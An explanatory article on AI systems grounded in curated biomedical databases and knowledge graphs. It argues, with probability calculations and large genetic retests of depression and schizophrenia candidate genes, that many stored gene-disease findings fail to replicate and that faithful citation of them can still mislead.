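# Medical AI grounded in curated databases whose findings often fail to replicate

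## How a published finding becomes a fact that an AI system retrieves

In artificial intelligence, grounding means basing a model's answer on an outside source or checking the answer against one. Without grounding, a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text) generates answers from patterns learned in training, and some of what it generates is made up. In biology and medicine, the outside source is often a curated database, whose entries are extracted from publications or checked by trained people, often using text-mining software.

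AI products that draw on scientific databases are now common. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) announced an app that draws on more than 60 of them, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a plugin that reaches more than 50 databases, literature sources and tools. Helia Mohammadi, who built a chatbot on top of Reactome, a database of the molecular steps inside cells, explained the appeal in the Ontario Institute for Cancer Research's *Users can now have a chat with one of biology’s most important databases* (2026). She said tools like ChatGPT would take any question in everyday language, "but you couldn't always trust the answers", while Reactome was curated by experts but hard to navigate.

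The appeal of connecting a model to a database depends on the database being right. For links between genes and disease, that is far from certain, because many of the records come from small studies whose results later researchers could not replicate. Connecting a model to such records could still make its answers more reliable. A record with a traceable source may well be better than the model's imperfect recall, and removing the database would not remove the influence of the bad studies, since the model was trained largely on the same literature. But a model that would otherwise have hedged or mentioned the later failures might instead repeat the discredited record with a citation attached. Determining whether the database helps requires evidence on how often its records are wrong and what models do with the wrong ones.

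### Genes, associations and replication

A gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a protein or a working RNA molecule. People's DNA differs at millions of positions, and each difference is called a variant. The most common kind, a change in a single letter, is called a single-nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP. To find variants that matter in a disease, researchers measure how often each SNP occurs in people with the disease (cases) and people without it (controls). *Association Claims in the Sequencing Era* describes this method. If the frequencies differ, researchers report an association, which may or may not be causal. For example, if the cases happen to have more ancestors from one part of the world than the controls do, many variants that have no effect will also differ in frequency.

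Findings about microRNAs enter the databases by a similar route. A microRNA is a short RNA, about 22 nucleotides long. It can reduce a gene's output by binding to the gene's messenger RNA, the working copy of its instructions. Researchers report that a microRNA's level is unusual in patients' blood or tumours, or that it acts on a particular gene, and curators turn these reports into entries.

Replication means finding the same effect, in the same direction, in new, independent data. If a variant is more common in patients in one study but more common in controls in the next, the second study has not replicated the first, even though both found an association.

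The first widely used design was the candidate-gene study, which tests one or a few genes that researchers choose in advance because they seem biologically plausible. A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, instead tests millions of variants across the genome, one by one. *Contribution of Genome-Wide Association Studies to Scientific Research* dates the first GWAS to 2005. According to *The Contribution of Genetic Modifiers to Ovarian Cancer Risk*, a candidate-gene study usually has hundreds of participants and accepts a result at p < 0.05, while a GWAS has tens of thousands and requires p < 5 × 10⁻⁸. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the variant had nothing to do with the disease. At a threshold of 0.05, about one irrelevant variant in twenty passes, so a GWAS that tested a million irrelevant variants would produce some 50,000 false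 hits. The GWAS threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ is 0.05 divided by a million.

*Robust Findings From 25 Years of PTSD Genetics Research* calls the replication record of candidate-gene findings "notoriously poor" and says researchers typically picked the wrong variants and assumed effects that were too large. The ovarian cancer review credits candidate-gene studies with high statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting an effect that exists. That is true only for large effects, since a study of a few hundred people has very little power to detect a small one. In depression, where the serotonin transporter gene is the famous case, *Major Depressive Disorder* counts more than 1,500 studies of more than 200 candidate genes, with conflicting results.

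### From paper to answer

An invented example shows what can happen to such a finding after publication. In 2003 a team compares 200 people with depression and 200 without. Each person has two copies of gene X, so each group has 400. A variant of the gene appears in 160 of the patients' copies (40%) and 132 of the controls' (33%). The odds ratio, (160/240) ÷ (132/268), is about 1.35, and p is about 0.04. The team publishes the result. Ten years later two research groups, each with tens of thousands of participants, test the same variant and find no difference between people with and without depression.

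A published paper may already lack information that a curator would need. *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* lists selective reporting of positive results among the faults of candidate-gene work. Suppose a team tested eight unrelated variants and reported only the one with a positive result. If none of the variants had a real effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 was 1 − 0.95⁸, or about one in three. A curator could not learn this from the paper, because it would not mention the other seven tests.

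A curator then reads the paper, or a text-mining program extracts a sentence from the abstract. Either one usually produces a triple, which records two things and the relation between them, such as (gene X, associated with, depression). *Biomedical Knowledge Graph* (Lu, Goi and colleagues, 2025) defines a knowledge graph as G = (E, R, F), where E is a set of entities, R is a set of relations, and F, the recorded facts, is a subset of E × R × E. This definition doesn't include details such as a sample of 400 participants or an odds ratio of 1.35. Builders can add a weight between 0 and 1 to each triple, but that single number then has to represent the sample, the effect, the design and the later history of the claim.

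Failed replications are even easier to lose. A study that finds no association produces no "associated with" triple, so its result is missing unless the database records negative results separately. A study that finds the opposite effect could produce the same triple as the original study and appear to support it.

The database stores the triple, typically with the paper's identifier and perhaps an evidence level, which is a label or score for how well supported the entry is. The identifier is part of the entry's provenance, the record of which study, method and curator it came from. At this point, a determined user can still look up the paper and check the sample size.

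Then someone merges the database with others into a knowledge graph, a database of entities joined by typed links. Much of the work is matching different names for the same thing. *Biomedical Knowledge Composition* (Kokash, Belloum and Grosso, 2026) gives the example of a disease that can appear as "breast carcinoma", "breast cancer", "malignant neoplasm of breast" and "Breast Neoplasms" in four vocabularies. Unless these names are matched, a query on one will miss links filed under the others.

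PrimeKG, a graph of 129,375 entities and about 4 million links, shows how much else this step can discard. In *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, Chandak, Huang and Zitnik (2023) describe downloading 84,038 curated associations from DisGeNET, a gene–disease database, and using them without further processing. They were stricter with Bgee, a database of gene activity, keeping only gold-quality entries with a corrected p-value of 0.01 or less. They then merged everything, dropped duplicate links, and list three fields for each link, which are the relation's name and the two entities' index numbers. Those fields don't identify the supporting papers, and they are the same for a link between gene X and depression whether one paper or forty reported it.

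*Bridging the computational-experimental gap*, a study that uses PrimeKG to look for Alzheimer's drugs, says this curation ensures data quality because it resolves duplicates and standardises drug names. Both steps are useful, but a patient would probably take "quality" to mean that the findings are true.

The data's age is another problem. Chandak and colleagues downloaded the DisGeNET file in May 2021, and Kokash and colleagues describe PrimeKG as a static 2022 snapshot with limited provenance. A copy that nobody has updated since then cannot include a failed replication from 2023. Kokash and colleagues warn that without versioned provenance, "stale edges silently corrupt downstream analyses" (an edge is a link).

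Newer graphs keep more information about the evidence behind each link. In *Unifying biomedical knowledge in a modern multimodal graph*, Vittor, Noori and colleagues (2026) argue that most biomedical graphs lack the metadata and provenance users need to assess the evidence. Their own graph, OptimusKG, merges duplicate records but retains the properties of each. A disease–gene link can carry several evidence scores, the number of supporting publications, and the years of the first and latest reports. The listed fields do not include sample size, effect size or null results. To validate the graph, the team had an AI agent search the literature on a sample of links and rate each from 1 (no supporting evidence) to 5 (more than six supporting papers, or substantial experimental evidence). The scale does not account for papers that contradict a link. The agent found some support for 70.0% of the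 sampled links.

Counting sources can also mislead because database teams import one another's entries. The system in *Cite What You Explore* (2026) scores each link's support as 0.4 times a term for how many curated resources list it plus 0.6 times a term for how closely it resembles the best-matching abstracts, and discards links that score below 0.3. Three curated resources are enough to keep a link that has no support from the text, but their agreement may not amount to replication. Vittor and colleagues list six upstream sources for DisGeNET, and all six also feed Open Targets, another large gene–disease resource, so one original entry could put a claim in both. The text term mostly measures whether an abstract is on the same topic, so an abstract reporting no association between gene X and depression would probably score well as support for a link between them.

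Finally, a user asks whether gene X has anything to do with depression. *Biomedical knowledge graph-optimized prompt generation for large language models* (Soman, Rose and colleagues, 2023) describes KG-RAG, a system built on a graph named SPOKE. The software recognises the disease in the question and finds the matching entity in the graph. It collects that entity's links and keeps those closest in meaning to the question (up to 150 for most tasks), regardless of how strong the evidence for them is. It then rewrites the links as English sentences and adds them to the model's input. The model answers that gene X is associated with depression, citing the source and, if the graph has any, statistical evidence. Soman and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the context depends on what the graph stores, and they do not claim that SPOKE is free of error or ready for clinical use.

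### Four ways of grounding

KG-RAG is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages or records and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. RAG can also fetch paragraphs from the papers themselves. The system in *AI Co-Scientist for Knowledge Synthesis in Medical Contexts* (2026) fetches both text passages and graph neighbourhoods, and gives sentence-level citations with its answers. Original text has an advantage over triples because a paragraph may still contain the sample size.

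A model can also query a graph or database directly, by turning the question into a formal query and building its answer from the matching entries. Anthropic's *Claude Science beta* lists a connector for querying Open Targets this way. A query can follow several links, such as from type 2 diabetes to its associated genes and then to small molecules that affect those genes, so a false link early in the chain carries through to the later results. Exact matching can also fail when names are written differently. Soman and colleagues compared KG-RAG with a method in which the model writes queries in Cypher, a graph query language. On 100 questions, the Cypher method retrieved the right context 75% of the time, against 97% for KG-RAG. When the researchers put the names in lower case, the Cypher method's rate fell to 0%.

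Some systems consult the database only after the model has drafted an answer. *GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 describe what a set of genes does, split the description into claims, and compared each claim with entries from 18 databases. Across 1,106 gene sets, it marked 84% of claims as supported and 8% as refuted, and it revised most of the descriptions that contained unsupported claims. The system marks a claim as refuted when the curated entries disagree with it, so a wrong entry can lead the model to delete a correct sentence.

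Training on database facts puts the records into the model itself. TransE, one method that Lu and colleagues describe, represents every entity and relation as a list of numbers and adjusts the numbers until, for each recorded triple, head plus relation is close to tail (**h** + **r** ≈ **t**). It then scores any new triple as −‖**h** + **r** − **t**‖, where scores nearer zero mean the triple is more plausible. Unless the builders weight the triples, a discredited one affects the numbers as much as a sound one. *BioMedKG* uses a more elaborate method to learn representations from an extended PrimeKG. Training also removes the last of the provenance, because the model has no record to cite when it answers. Withdrawing a bad record requires training the model again.

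### Faithfulness and truth

An answer is faithful if it agrees with its source and true if it agrees with the facts. In the invented case, the retrieved record links gene X to depression, so a model that reports the link is faithful but almost certainly wrong. If the model disregarded the record and answered that large studies had found no link, it would be right but unfaithful. A model's deference rate is the share of cases in which it gives the answer its retrieved record supports. Whether a high rate is desirable depends on how accurate the records are.

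Many safeguards test whether an AI system's output is faithful to its sources. *AI Co-Scientist for Knowledge Synthesis in Medical Contexts* requires retrieved passages to support every substantive claim. Anthropic describes a reviewer agent that flags incorrect citations and untraceable numbers. These checks are useful because they can catch invented references, which are a serious fault. They do not test whether the study behind a genuine reference would replicate.

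A careful reader who checks the citation runs into the same limit. The link works, and the abstract of the published paper contains the claim. Readers can often spot an invented citation by clicking the link, but an accurate report of a false finding passes that check. The details that would raise doubt, such as 400 participants, p = 0.04, and two large later studies that found no effect, dropped out between the paper and the answer. The reader would have to search for the later studies without any particular reason to suspect they exist.

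## What probability theory predicts about stored findings and grounded answers

A reader could have worked out, without any later study, that the 2003 finding about gene X was probably false. The calculation requires the study's power, its significance threshold (α) and the share of tested associations that are real (the prior probability).

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, made this calculation famous. Let R be the number of real associations for every unreal one among those a field tests. The share of real associations that reach significance equals the power, and the share of unreal ones that do so equals α. The probability that a significant finding is true is therefore

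power × R ÷ (power × R + α).

The result is easier to use as odds. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, write it as

odds after the study = odds before the study × (power ÷ α).

With the conventional 80% power and α = 0.05, a significant result multiplies a hypothesis's odds of being true by 16. Power cannot exceed 100%, so at this threshold the multiplier cannot exceed 20. A hypothesis that starts with odds worse than 1 to 20 is therefore still more likely false than true after a significant result.

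### A typical candidate-gene study

A large retest of depression's candidate genes gives realistic sample sizes. The strongest signal in a genome-wide association study of about 480,000 people had an odds ratio of only 1.044, and detecting it with 80% power at α = 0.05 would take about 34,100 people. The median candidate gene-by-environment study, which tests whether a variant has a larger effect under some condition such as stress, had 345 participants.

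The expected test statistic grows with the square root of the sample size. Cutting the sample about a hundredfold therefore shrinks the statistic about tenfold, from 2.8 standard errors to 0.28, well below the 1.96 needed for significance. Chance variation would still push the result past 1.96 about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if the variant had no effect. Even 6% is an overestimate, because most real variants have smaller effects and interactions usually take more people to detect than plain associations.

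Suppose that one in 100 of the associations researchers test is real. This figure is only an illustration, but it assumes that researchers choose candidates a hundred times better than chance would in Ioannidis's schizophrenia example, where ten of 100,000 variants have a real association. Out of 10,000 tested associations, 100 are real, and 6 of those reach significance. Of the 9,900 that aren't real, 495 also reach significance. Only 6 of the 501 positive findings, or 1.2%, are therefore true.

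Those six can also be wrong about the direction and size of the effect. At this power, about a fifth of the significant results for a real variant point in the wrong direction. A 345-person study also needs an odds ratio of roughly 1.35, the value reported in the invented study of gene X, to reach significance. If the true odds ratio is 1.044, a significant result must therefore exaggerate the effect about sevenfold on the log scale.

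The table shows how the answer changes with the prior and the design. It makes no allowance for bias.

| Prior probability | 345 people, α = 0.05 (odds × 1.2) | 80% power, α = 0.05 (odds × 16) | GWAS with 50% power, α = 5 × 10⁻⁸ (odds × 10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.02% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.2% | 14% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 12% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 2 | 55% | 94% | over 99.9% |

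Geneticists chose the GWAS threshold partly by this reasoning. As Bayarri and colleagues recount, the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a British research group, assumed in 2007 that the prior odds were 1 to 100,000 and the power 50%. To get odds of 10 to 1 in favor of each discovery, it needed an α of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The group reported 21 associations, nearly all of which have since replicated. *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS* (Chen, Boehnke and colleagues, 2021) traces the stricter value now in use, 5 × 10⁻⁸, to an earlier proposal made in response to the many false positives from candidate-gene studies.

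A strict significance threshold would not make a small study's findings reliable. At a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, a study of 345 people would have about one chance in eight million of detecting the strongest depression signal, and a positive result would multiply the odds of a real association by only about 2.5. A 50% chance of detecting it would require about 129,000 people. When Chen and colleagues relaxed the threshold to 5 × 10⁻⁷ in simulations, 18% of the extra discoveries were false in studies of about 20,000 people, compared with 8% in studies of more than 120,000.

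### Objections to the calculation

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but they thought Ioannidis's proof was partly circular because the only designs whose findings came out more likely true than false were those he had given a prior of at least 50%. They also objected to his treating p = 0.001 and p = 0.049 alike, as "significant", and to his bias term, u, which greatly weakened the evidence from every study. This term is the share of analyses that would have been negative but that researchers report as positive.

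In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, Ioannidis (2007) pointed out that his equations work with any significance threshold and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. He argued that most findings outside large trials would probably have less than a 50% chance of being true, even with no bias. He also showed that the probability that a finding is true cannot exceed R ÷ (R + u), however large the study or strict the threshold.

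The objection about p-values is right in general but matters little for candidate genes. In a 345-person study of an effect as small as the depression signal, even p = 0.001 would multiply the odds by only about 1.4 if the researchers hadn't predicted a direction. Bias matters more for good studies than for bad ones. With a prior of 1 in 100 and bias of u = 0.10, even a perfect sample could not push the probability above about 9%, while the small study's result falls only from 1.2% to 1.1%. The main weakness of the calculation is the prior, which no formula can supply. If half the candidates are real, even a tiny study looks much better, as the table's bottom row shows.

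Other critics tried to avoid assuming a prior. *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true* (2013) estimated the false share directly from published p-values. Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, cite its figure as 14% and reached 13% themselves for clinical trials in leading journals. They used an upper bound that depends on the discovery rate, the share of all tests that come out significant:

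maximum false share = (1 − discovery rate) ÷ discovery rate × α ÷ (1 − α).

Schimmack and Bartoš estimated a discovery rate of 30% after correcting for selective publication, which gives an upper bound of about 12% on the false discovery rate. Replication Index's *Why Most Published Clinical Trials Are Not False (Ioannidis & Trikalinos, 2007)* (2025) similarly argues that low power does not automatically make half of published results false. That is true where researchers test plausible hypotheses. In the depression example, though, the discovery rate is 501 in 10,000, and the same formula gives a bound of nearly 100%. Schimmack and Bartoš warn against applying their estimate to other fields.

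Another objection is that effects aren't simply real or absent, since many variants have a tiny effect. In *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022) simulated literatures in which effects varied continuously and counted a finding as true if the effect exceeded a minimum size. For an underpowered exploratory study, Ioannidis's formula gives a 12% chance that a positive finding is true, and their simulations gave 12% to 14%. At low power, estimates were also more exaggerated and more often had the wrong sign.

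### Ten papers, or one paper ten times

A database entry that cites ten papers can still be probably false if the studies had low power. If each paper reports an independent positive study with 6% power, each multiplies the odds that the finding is true by 1.2. Ten such studies multiply the odds by about 6.2, which raises a 1% prior to about 6%, and it would take 26 to raise it above 50%. Two positive studies with 80% power would raise the same prior to 72%.

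*Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) covers the more realistic case in which some studies are negative. If at least three of ten studies are positive, its formula gives a finding with a 1-in-100 prior a 47% chance of being true when power is 80%, but only 1.6% when power is 6%. The paper also cites a survey of published gene–disease associations in which only six of the 166 associations studied three or more times replicated consistently.

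Their formula assumes that researchers report everything. With u = 0.10, each positive paper multiplies the odds by only 1.06, and ten papers leave the probability at 1.8%. If negative results disappear altogether, the number of positive papers is almost meaningless, because someone who sees only ten positive papers can't tell whether they came from about 200 tests of an association with no effect or about 167 tests of the weak but real one.

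In "hot" fields, many teams test the same association. Ioannidis calculated that if all we know is that at least one team got a positive result, the association is less likely to be true the more teams tested it. Goodman and Greenland replied that this doesn't make any individual study less reliable. Both points are correct, but Ioannidis's calculation applies to a database that adds a link after any positive paper and stores no negative ones. With a 1-in-100 prior and 80% power, a single team's positive result is 14% likely to be true. If ten teams test the association and the database records only that there was at least one positive result, the probability is about 2.5%.

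Merging databases adds another problem, double counting. One positive study with 80% power multiplies the odds that a finding is true by 16, which raises a 1% prior to 14%. If three databases then copy the paper's claim, someone who treats the entries as independent studies will multiply the odds by 16 three times and arrive at 98%. The correct probability is still 14%. Curators would have copied the paper whether or not its finding was true, so the copies don't change the odds.

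Removing duplicate links, as PrimeKG's builders did, prevents double counting but also hides genuine replications. Counting independent findings correctly requires identifying each underlying study, and preferably its participants, since two papers can analyse the same patients. Treating a model's agreement with a retrieved record as further evidence can also be double counting, because the model may have learned the claim from the paper that the record cites.

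### When a database makes a model more accurate

Let p be the share of retrieved entries that are true, d the model's deference rate, and a its accuracy on the same questions without the database. When the model defers, it is right with probability p. Otherwise it falls back on its own answer, which is right with probability a. So

accuracy = d·p + (1 − d)·a.

Grounding changes accuracy by d·(p − a), where d is the rate at which the model defers to the database, p is the share of the database's findings that are correct, and a is the model's accuracy without the database. The change is positive only if p exceeds a. For a model with a = 0.70 and d = 0.95, a database with p = 0.95 raises accuracy to about 94%, and one with p = 0.30 lowers it to 32%. A higher deference rate increases both the gain and the loss.

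An average value of p can mislead. Suppose half of a database's entries come from GWAS, and 99% of those are correct, while the other half come from small candidate-gene studies, and 1.2% of those are correct. Overall p is about 0.50, but the same model would answer about 98% of the GWAS questions correctly and 5% of the candidate-gene ones. Grounding would do less damage if the model's accuracy on candidate genes without the database were below 70%, which is plausible because it learned from the same literature.

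The formula assumes that the model defers to true and false entries equally often. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, prove a version without this assumption. If databases differ only in their share *p* of right entries, the score of any system with a fixed way of using them is *p* times its score on right entries plus (1 − *p*) times its score on wrong ones. The score is still linear in *p*, but the break-even point need not equal *a*.

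In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) tested five models on 700 multiple-choice questions with no documents, with accurate documents, and with documents that supported a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.6%, 99.7% and about 75%, so using documents would match its unaided score if only about 16% of questions drew accurate documents and the rest drew false ones. Qwen3-32B scored higher without documents (83.1%) but fell to about 30% with false ones, so its break-even point is about 76%. These were academic questions that the models had probably seen in training. A discredited gene association may be harder to reject, because much of a model's training data supports it.

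Retrieval can also fail without returning anything false, which the formula doesn't account for. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model told to answer only from its context was about six points less accurate with ordinary retrieved passages than with none. When the passages were true but off-topic, the model abstained in all 147 runs, even on questions it could answer without them.

A useful warning breaks the assumption of equal deference by making the model defer less to false entries than to true ones. On the bad database, where p = 0.30 and a = 0.70, a blanket warning that cuts deference from 0.95 to 0.50 raises accuracy from 32% to 50%. No blanket warning can raise it above 70%, the model's accuracy without the database. The same warning on the good database would lower accuracy from 94% to about 83%. But if a warning cuts deference to false entries to 0.10 and leaves it at 0.95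 for true ones, accuracy on the bad database reaches 74%, which is higher than the model reaches alone because the true entries correct some of its errors.

A warning that an entry may be false needs information that differs between true and false entries, such as sample size, significance threshold or a failed replication. Disagreement between the model and the record isn't enough. Pham Van and Tran examined a method that gives retrieved context more weight the more it changes the model's prediction. When the context was wrong, its average weight was 0.375 if the model's own answer was right and 0.367 if it wasn't, so the weight could not be used to tell which source to trust.

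Their own system combines confidence estimates for the model's knowledge with a user's estimate of how often the context is correct. When they supplied the true share of correct contexts, the system matched or beat the best fixed method at every mixture of correct and incorrect contexts, by up to 26 points. The advantage disappeared on questions where the model lacked the knowledge to correct an incorrect record.

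## Large genetic studies that retested candidate genes

Researchers can estimate the missing prior, the share of tested candidates that really affect a disease, by retesting the same variants in samples large enough to detect effects as large as the original studies reported. They have done this thoroughly for depression and schizophrenia, and very few of the best-known candidates held up.

### Early warnings

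Long before the large retests, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2002), in *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies*, counted more than 600 reported associations between common variants and disease. Of the 166 associations studied repeatedly, only six replicated consistently, meaning that at least 75% of the follow-up studies were positive, according to *Genetics in psychiatry*. Well over half of the other 160 replicated at least once, so each of those would have at least two supporting papers in a database that stores only positive results.

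A later analysis examined 25 associations more closely, using 301 studies. The pooled follow-up studies supported eight of them, with small effects. That proportion is much higher than six in 166, but the pooled studies were published ones, and journals publish positive results more readily.

Duncan and Keller (2011), in *A Critical Review of the First 10 Years of Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction*, showed how strong that preference can be. They collected 103 studies from 2000 to 2009 that tested whether a gene's effect depends on a person's circumstances. Of 47 first reports, 45 (96%) were positive, compared with 10 of 37 replication attempts (27%). They concluded that researchers had probably tested many more interactions than they had published.

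Even the 27% may be too high. Real effects should replicate more often in larger studies, but the positive replications had a median of 154 participants and the negative ones 377. Of the 27 negative replications, the ten published without a new positive interaction had a median of 1,019 participants. The other 17 appeared in papers that also reported a new positive interaction. A curator who recorded only the positive findings from one of those papers would add the new claim and leave the old one unchanged.

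### The serotonin transporter and stress

The most famous candidate is a variant of SLC6A4, the gene for the protein that carries serotonin back into nerve cells. The variant, 5-HTTLPR, is a stretch of repeated DNA near the start of the gene that comes in a short and a long form. Cells with the short form make less of this protein. Serotonin was already central to theories of depression, and the variant was easy to measure with 1990s technology. Early studies reported promising associations, but attempts to replicate them had inconsistent results.

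In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues offered a way to reconcile them. They reported that people with one or two short copies were more likely to become depressed after childhood maltreatment or other stressful events, and that two copies had a larger effect than one. The variant made no difference among people who had not experienced stress. More than a hundred publications later examined the idea.

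Two meta-analyses of this literature that stayed close to the original design, with five and ten published studies, found no interaction. Two broader ones, with 56 and 81 studies, reported strong evidence for it. Duncan and Keller examined the 56-study analysis and found that it counted hip fractures as a stressor and physical distress as an outcome. It also included 11 studies of people who had all experienced the stressor, a design that can't test an interaction. At least one study it counted as supportive showed the opposite effect under the original statistical model. The odds that a study in this set replicated the 2003 result fell by 10% for every 100 extra participants.

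Most close replications of the original study failed, while most loose ones succeeded, the reverse of what a real effect would produce. Duncan and Keller cite simulations in which a loose definition of replication gave false positives up to 96% of the time. A database triple such as (SLC6A4, associated with, depression) is about as loose as a definition can be, because it fits all of these studies regardless of the stressor, the variant or the direction of the effect.

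Culverhouse, Saccone and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative meta-analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction*, tried to settle the question with original data. They invited research groups that had measured 5-HTTLPR, depression and stress in at least 300 people, whether or not those groups had published on the question. They published the protocol before the analysis, and each group ran the same script on its own data. The analysis covered 31 datasets and 38,802 people of European ancestry.

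Women and people with a history of maltreatment had higher rates of depression, so the data were good enough to show known risk factors. The interaction between maltreatment and the short form had a p-value of 0.49 for lifetime depression. For current depression, the main estimates all leaned against the 2003 claim. A few of the many other analyses had p-values below 0.05, in both directions. Two that favoured the claim came from small groups of young adults (583 and 1,142 people) in whom stress seemed to protect against depression, which is a good reason to distrust those results. Adding the 2003 study's own estimates to comparable analyses didn't produce a significant result either. Culverhouse and colleagues don't rule out the interaction, but they conclude that if it exists, it is modest and appears only in limited situations.

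### Eighteen depression genes

Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, retested the most studied candidate genes for depression in a single study. They searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, for depression studies published between 1991 and 2016, and found 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times. For 16 of the genes, one variant accounted for a large share of the research. 5-HTTLPR alone appeared in 38% of the studies. They registered their analysis plan before running the main tests.

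The data came from UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 British volunteers, and the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium (PGC), which pools genetic data from many research groups. Border and colleagues used eight measures of depression, including lifetime diagnosis, current severity, number of episodes and severe recurrent illness. Samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people. UK Biobank had not measured 5-HTTLPR and three other repeat variants, so the team inferred them from nearby SNPs, with an accuracy of about 92% or better.

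They also used a more lenient threshold than the GWAS standard, requiring a p-value of about 0.003 (0.05 ÷ 16) on any measure. In some 120 tests of the variants' direct effects, about 0.4 would be expected to pass by chance. One variant, in the gene COMT, passed. Each copy of one form of it lowered current severity scores by 1.7%, an effect that would take more than 100,000 people to detect reliably. The lowest p-value for 5-HTTLPR on any measure was 0.14.

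The interaction tests covered childhood trauma, trauma in adulthood, recent trauma, neighbourhood deprivation and whether a stressful event had preceded the depression. None of the 512 tests reached the significance threshold, though chance alone would produce one or two significant results on average. Childhood trauma itself raised the odds of a lifetime diagnosis by about 66%. The odds ratio for its interaction with 5-HTTLPR was 0.988 (p = 0.91).

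To test whether researchers had picked the right genes but the wrong variants, the team combined the evidence from all the common variants in and around each gene. Only DRD2, a dopamine receptor gene, stood out, strongly in the PGC data but on none of the UK Biobank measures. As a set, the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than other genes.

A variant can fail a test in a sample this large and still have a small effect. When Border and colleagues looked in UK Biobank for the 16 strongest PGC signals, only three passed the same threshold. Median power was 14%, so this was about as many as they expected if the effects were real but tiny. But candidate-gene studies had reported much larger effects. A study of 1,000 people has a 50% chance of detecting a variant that raises risk by about 16% per copy, and the retest had nearly 100% power to detect an effect of that size. Any of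 the 16 candidate variants could still change the risk of depression by a percent or so, but none has an effect as large as the candidate-gene studies reported.

None of the 16 variants held up. If they are representative of well-studied depression candidates, at most about 17% of such findings are true (95% upper limit). A model that answered yes-or-no questions about these variants at random would be right more often than one that repeated the published claims.

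### A catalogue of schizophrenia genes

Schizophrenia research went through the same cycle. A 2005 review, *The Genetics of Schizophrenia*, listed 12 candidate genes, many reported in leading journals, and judged the evidence encouraging but too weak to call any of them a clear cause. Three years later, researchers launched SzGene, a database that came to cover more than 1,700 studies and 1,008 genes. *The genetic validation of heterogeneity in schizophrenia* describes it as including all case–control association studies published in peer-reviewed journals and combining the results for each variant by a uniform method. This is far more careful than storing a triple for each positive paper, because it also counts negative studies.

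SzGene's curators stopped updating it in 2011. *The schizophrenia genetics knowledgebase* (Liu, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2019) extended it to early 2017. The team found 3,320 publications on 20,570 variants, but only 550 variants had usable data from four or more independent studies, enough for a meta-analysis. Eleven of the 550 were significant after correction for the number of tests. For nine of those, the team also listed the result from the PGC's schizophrenia GWAS, which included 34,241 patients and 45,604 controls.

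| Nearest gene or genes | Candidate-gene studies pooled | Pooled odds ratio | GWAS odds ratio | GWAS p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZNF804A | 33 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| PRSS16/POM121L2 | 15 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| PGBD1 | 13 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 6 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| CACNA1C | 9 | 1.18 | 1.10 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| MTHFR | 45 | 1.12 | 1.007 | 0.55 |
| ARVCF | 6 | 1.64 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| PDE4B | 4 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
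| DAOA | 4 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| TRAM1L1/NDST3 | 4 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |

An odds ratio below 1 means the counted version of the variant is rarer in patients, so 0.92 and 0.93 agree closely. The first four variants in the table clearly replicated. For ARVCF and TRAM1L1/NDST3, the GWAS found some sign of an effect, but in the opposite direction.

MTHFR, a gene involved in processing the vitamin folate, had the most studies. The 45 studies included 14,242 patients and 18,541 controls, and the 95% confidence interval for their pooled odds ratio was 1.06 to 1.18. The GWAS figures imply an interval of about 0.985 to 1.03, which doesn't overlap with the first. If the true odds ratio were 1.12, the GWAS estimate should have been about ten standard errors from no effect, but it was about 0.6 standard errors away.

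The pooled studies had many participants in total but averaged only about 730 each. Liu and colleagues note that candidate-gene studies rarely correct for differences in ancestry between patients and controls, and that their own pooling method can give small studies too much weight. MTHFR still passed after they checked for publication bias and adjusted for it where they found it.

The GWAS data came from people of European ancestry, while the 45 studies covered several populations, so MTHFR could still have an effect only in some groups, such as East Asians. Liu and colleagues keep MTHFR on their list of associated loci and call for more data, though they note that it hasn't reached the GWAS threshold. An answer to a general question about MTHFR and schizophrenia would need to include all of this. A system that ranked links by number of papers would put MTHFR, with 45 papers, above ZNF804A,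 with 33.

The 33 candidate-gene studies of ZNF804A agree almost exactly with the GWAS, but earlier GWAS had already reported the ZNF804A variant, along with the other three variants that clearly held up. Liu and colleagues infer that most of the candidate-gene studies of these four variants were done to follow up GWAS findings. Of the five variants that failed, three (those for MTHFR, DAOA and ARVCF) were in regions that no schizophrenia GWAS had implicated.

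The earlier pooled analysis supported eight of 25 associations, including two with schizophrenia. Those two involved DRD3 and HTR2A, which encode a dopamine receptor and a serotonin receptor. Neither gene appears in the 11 results that passed in 2019.

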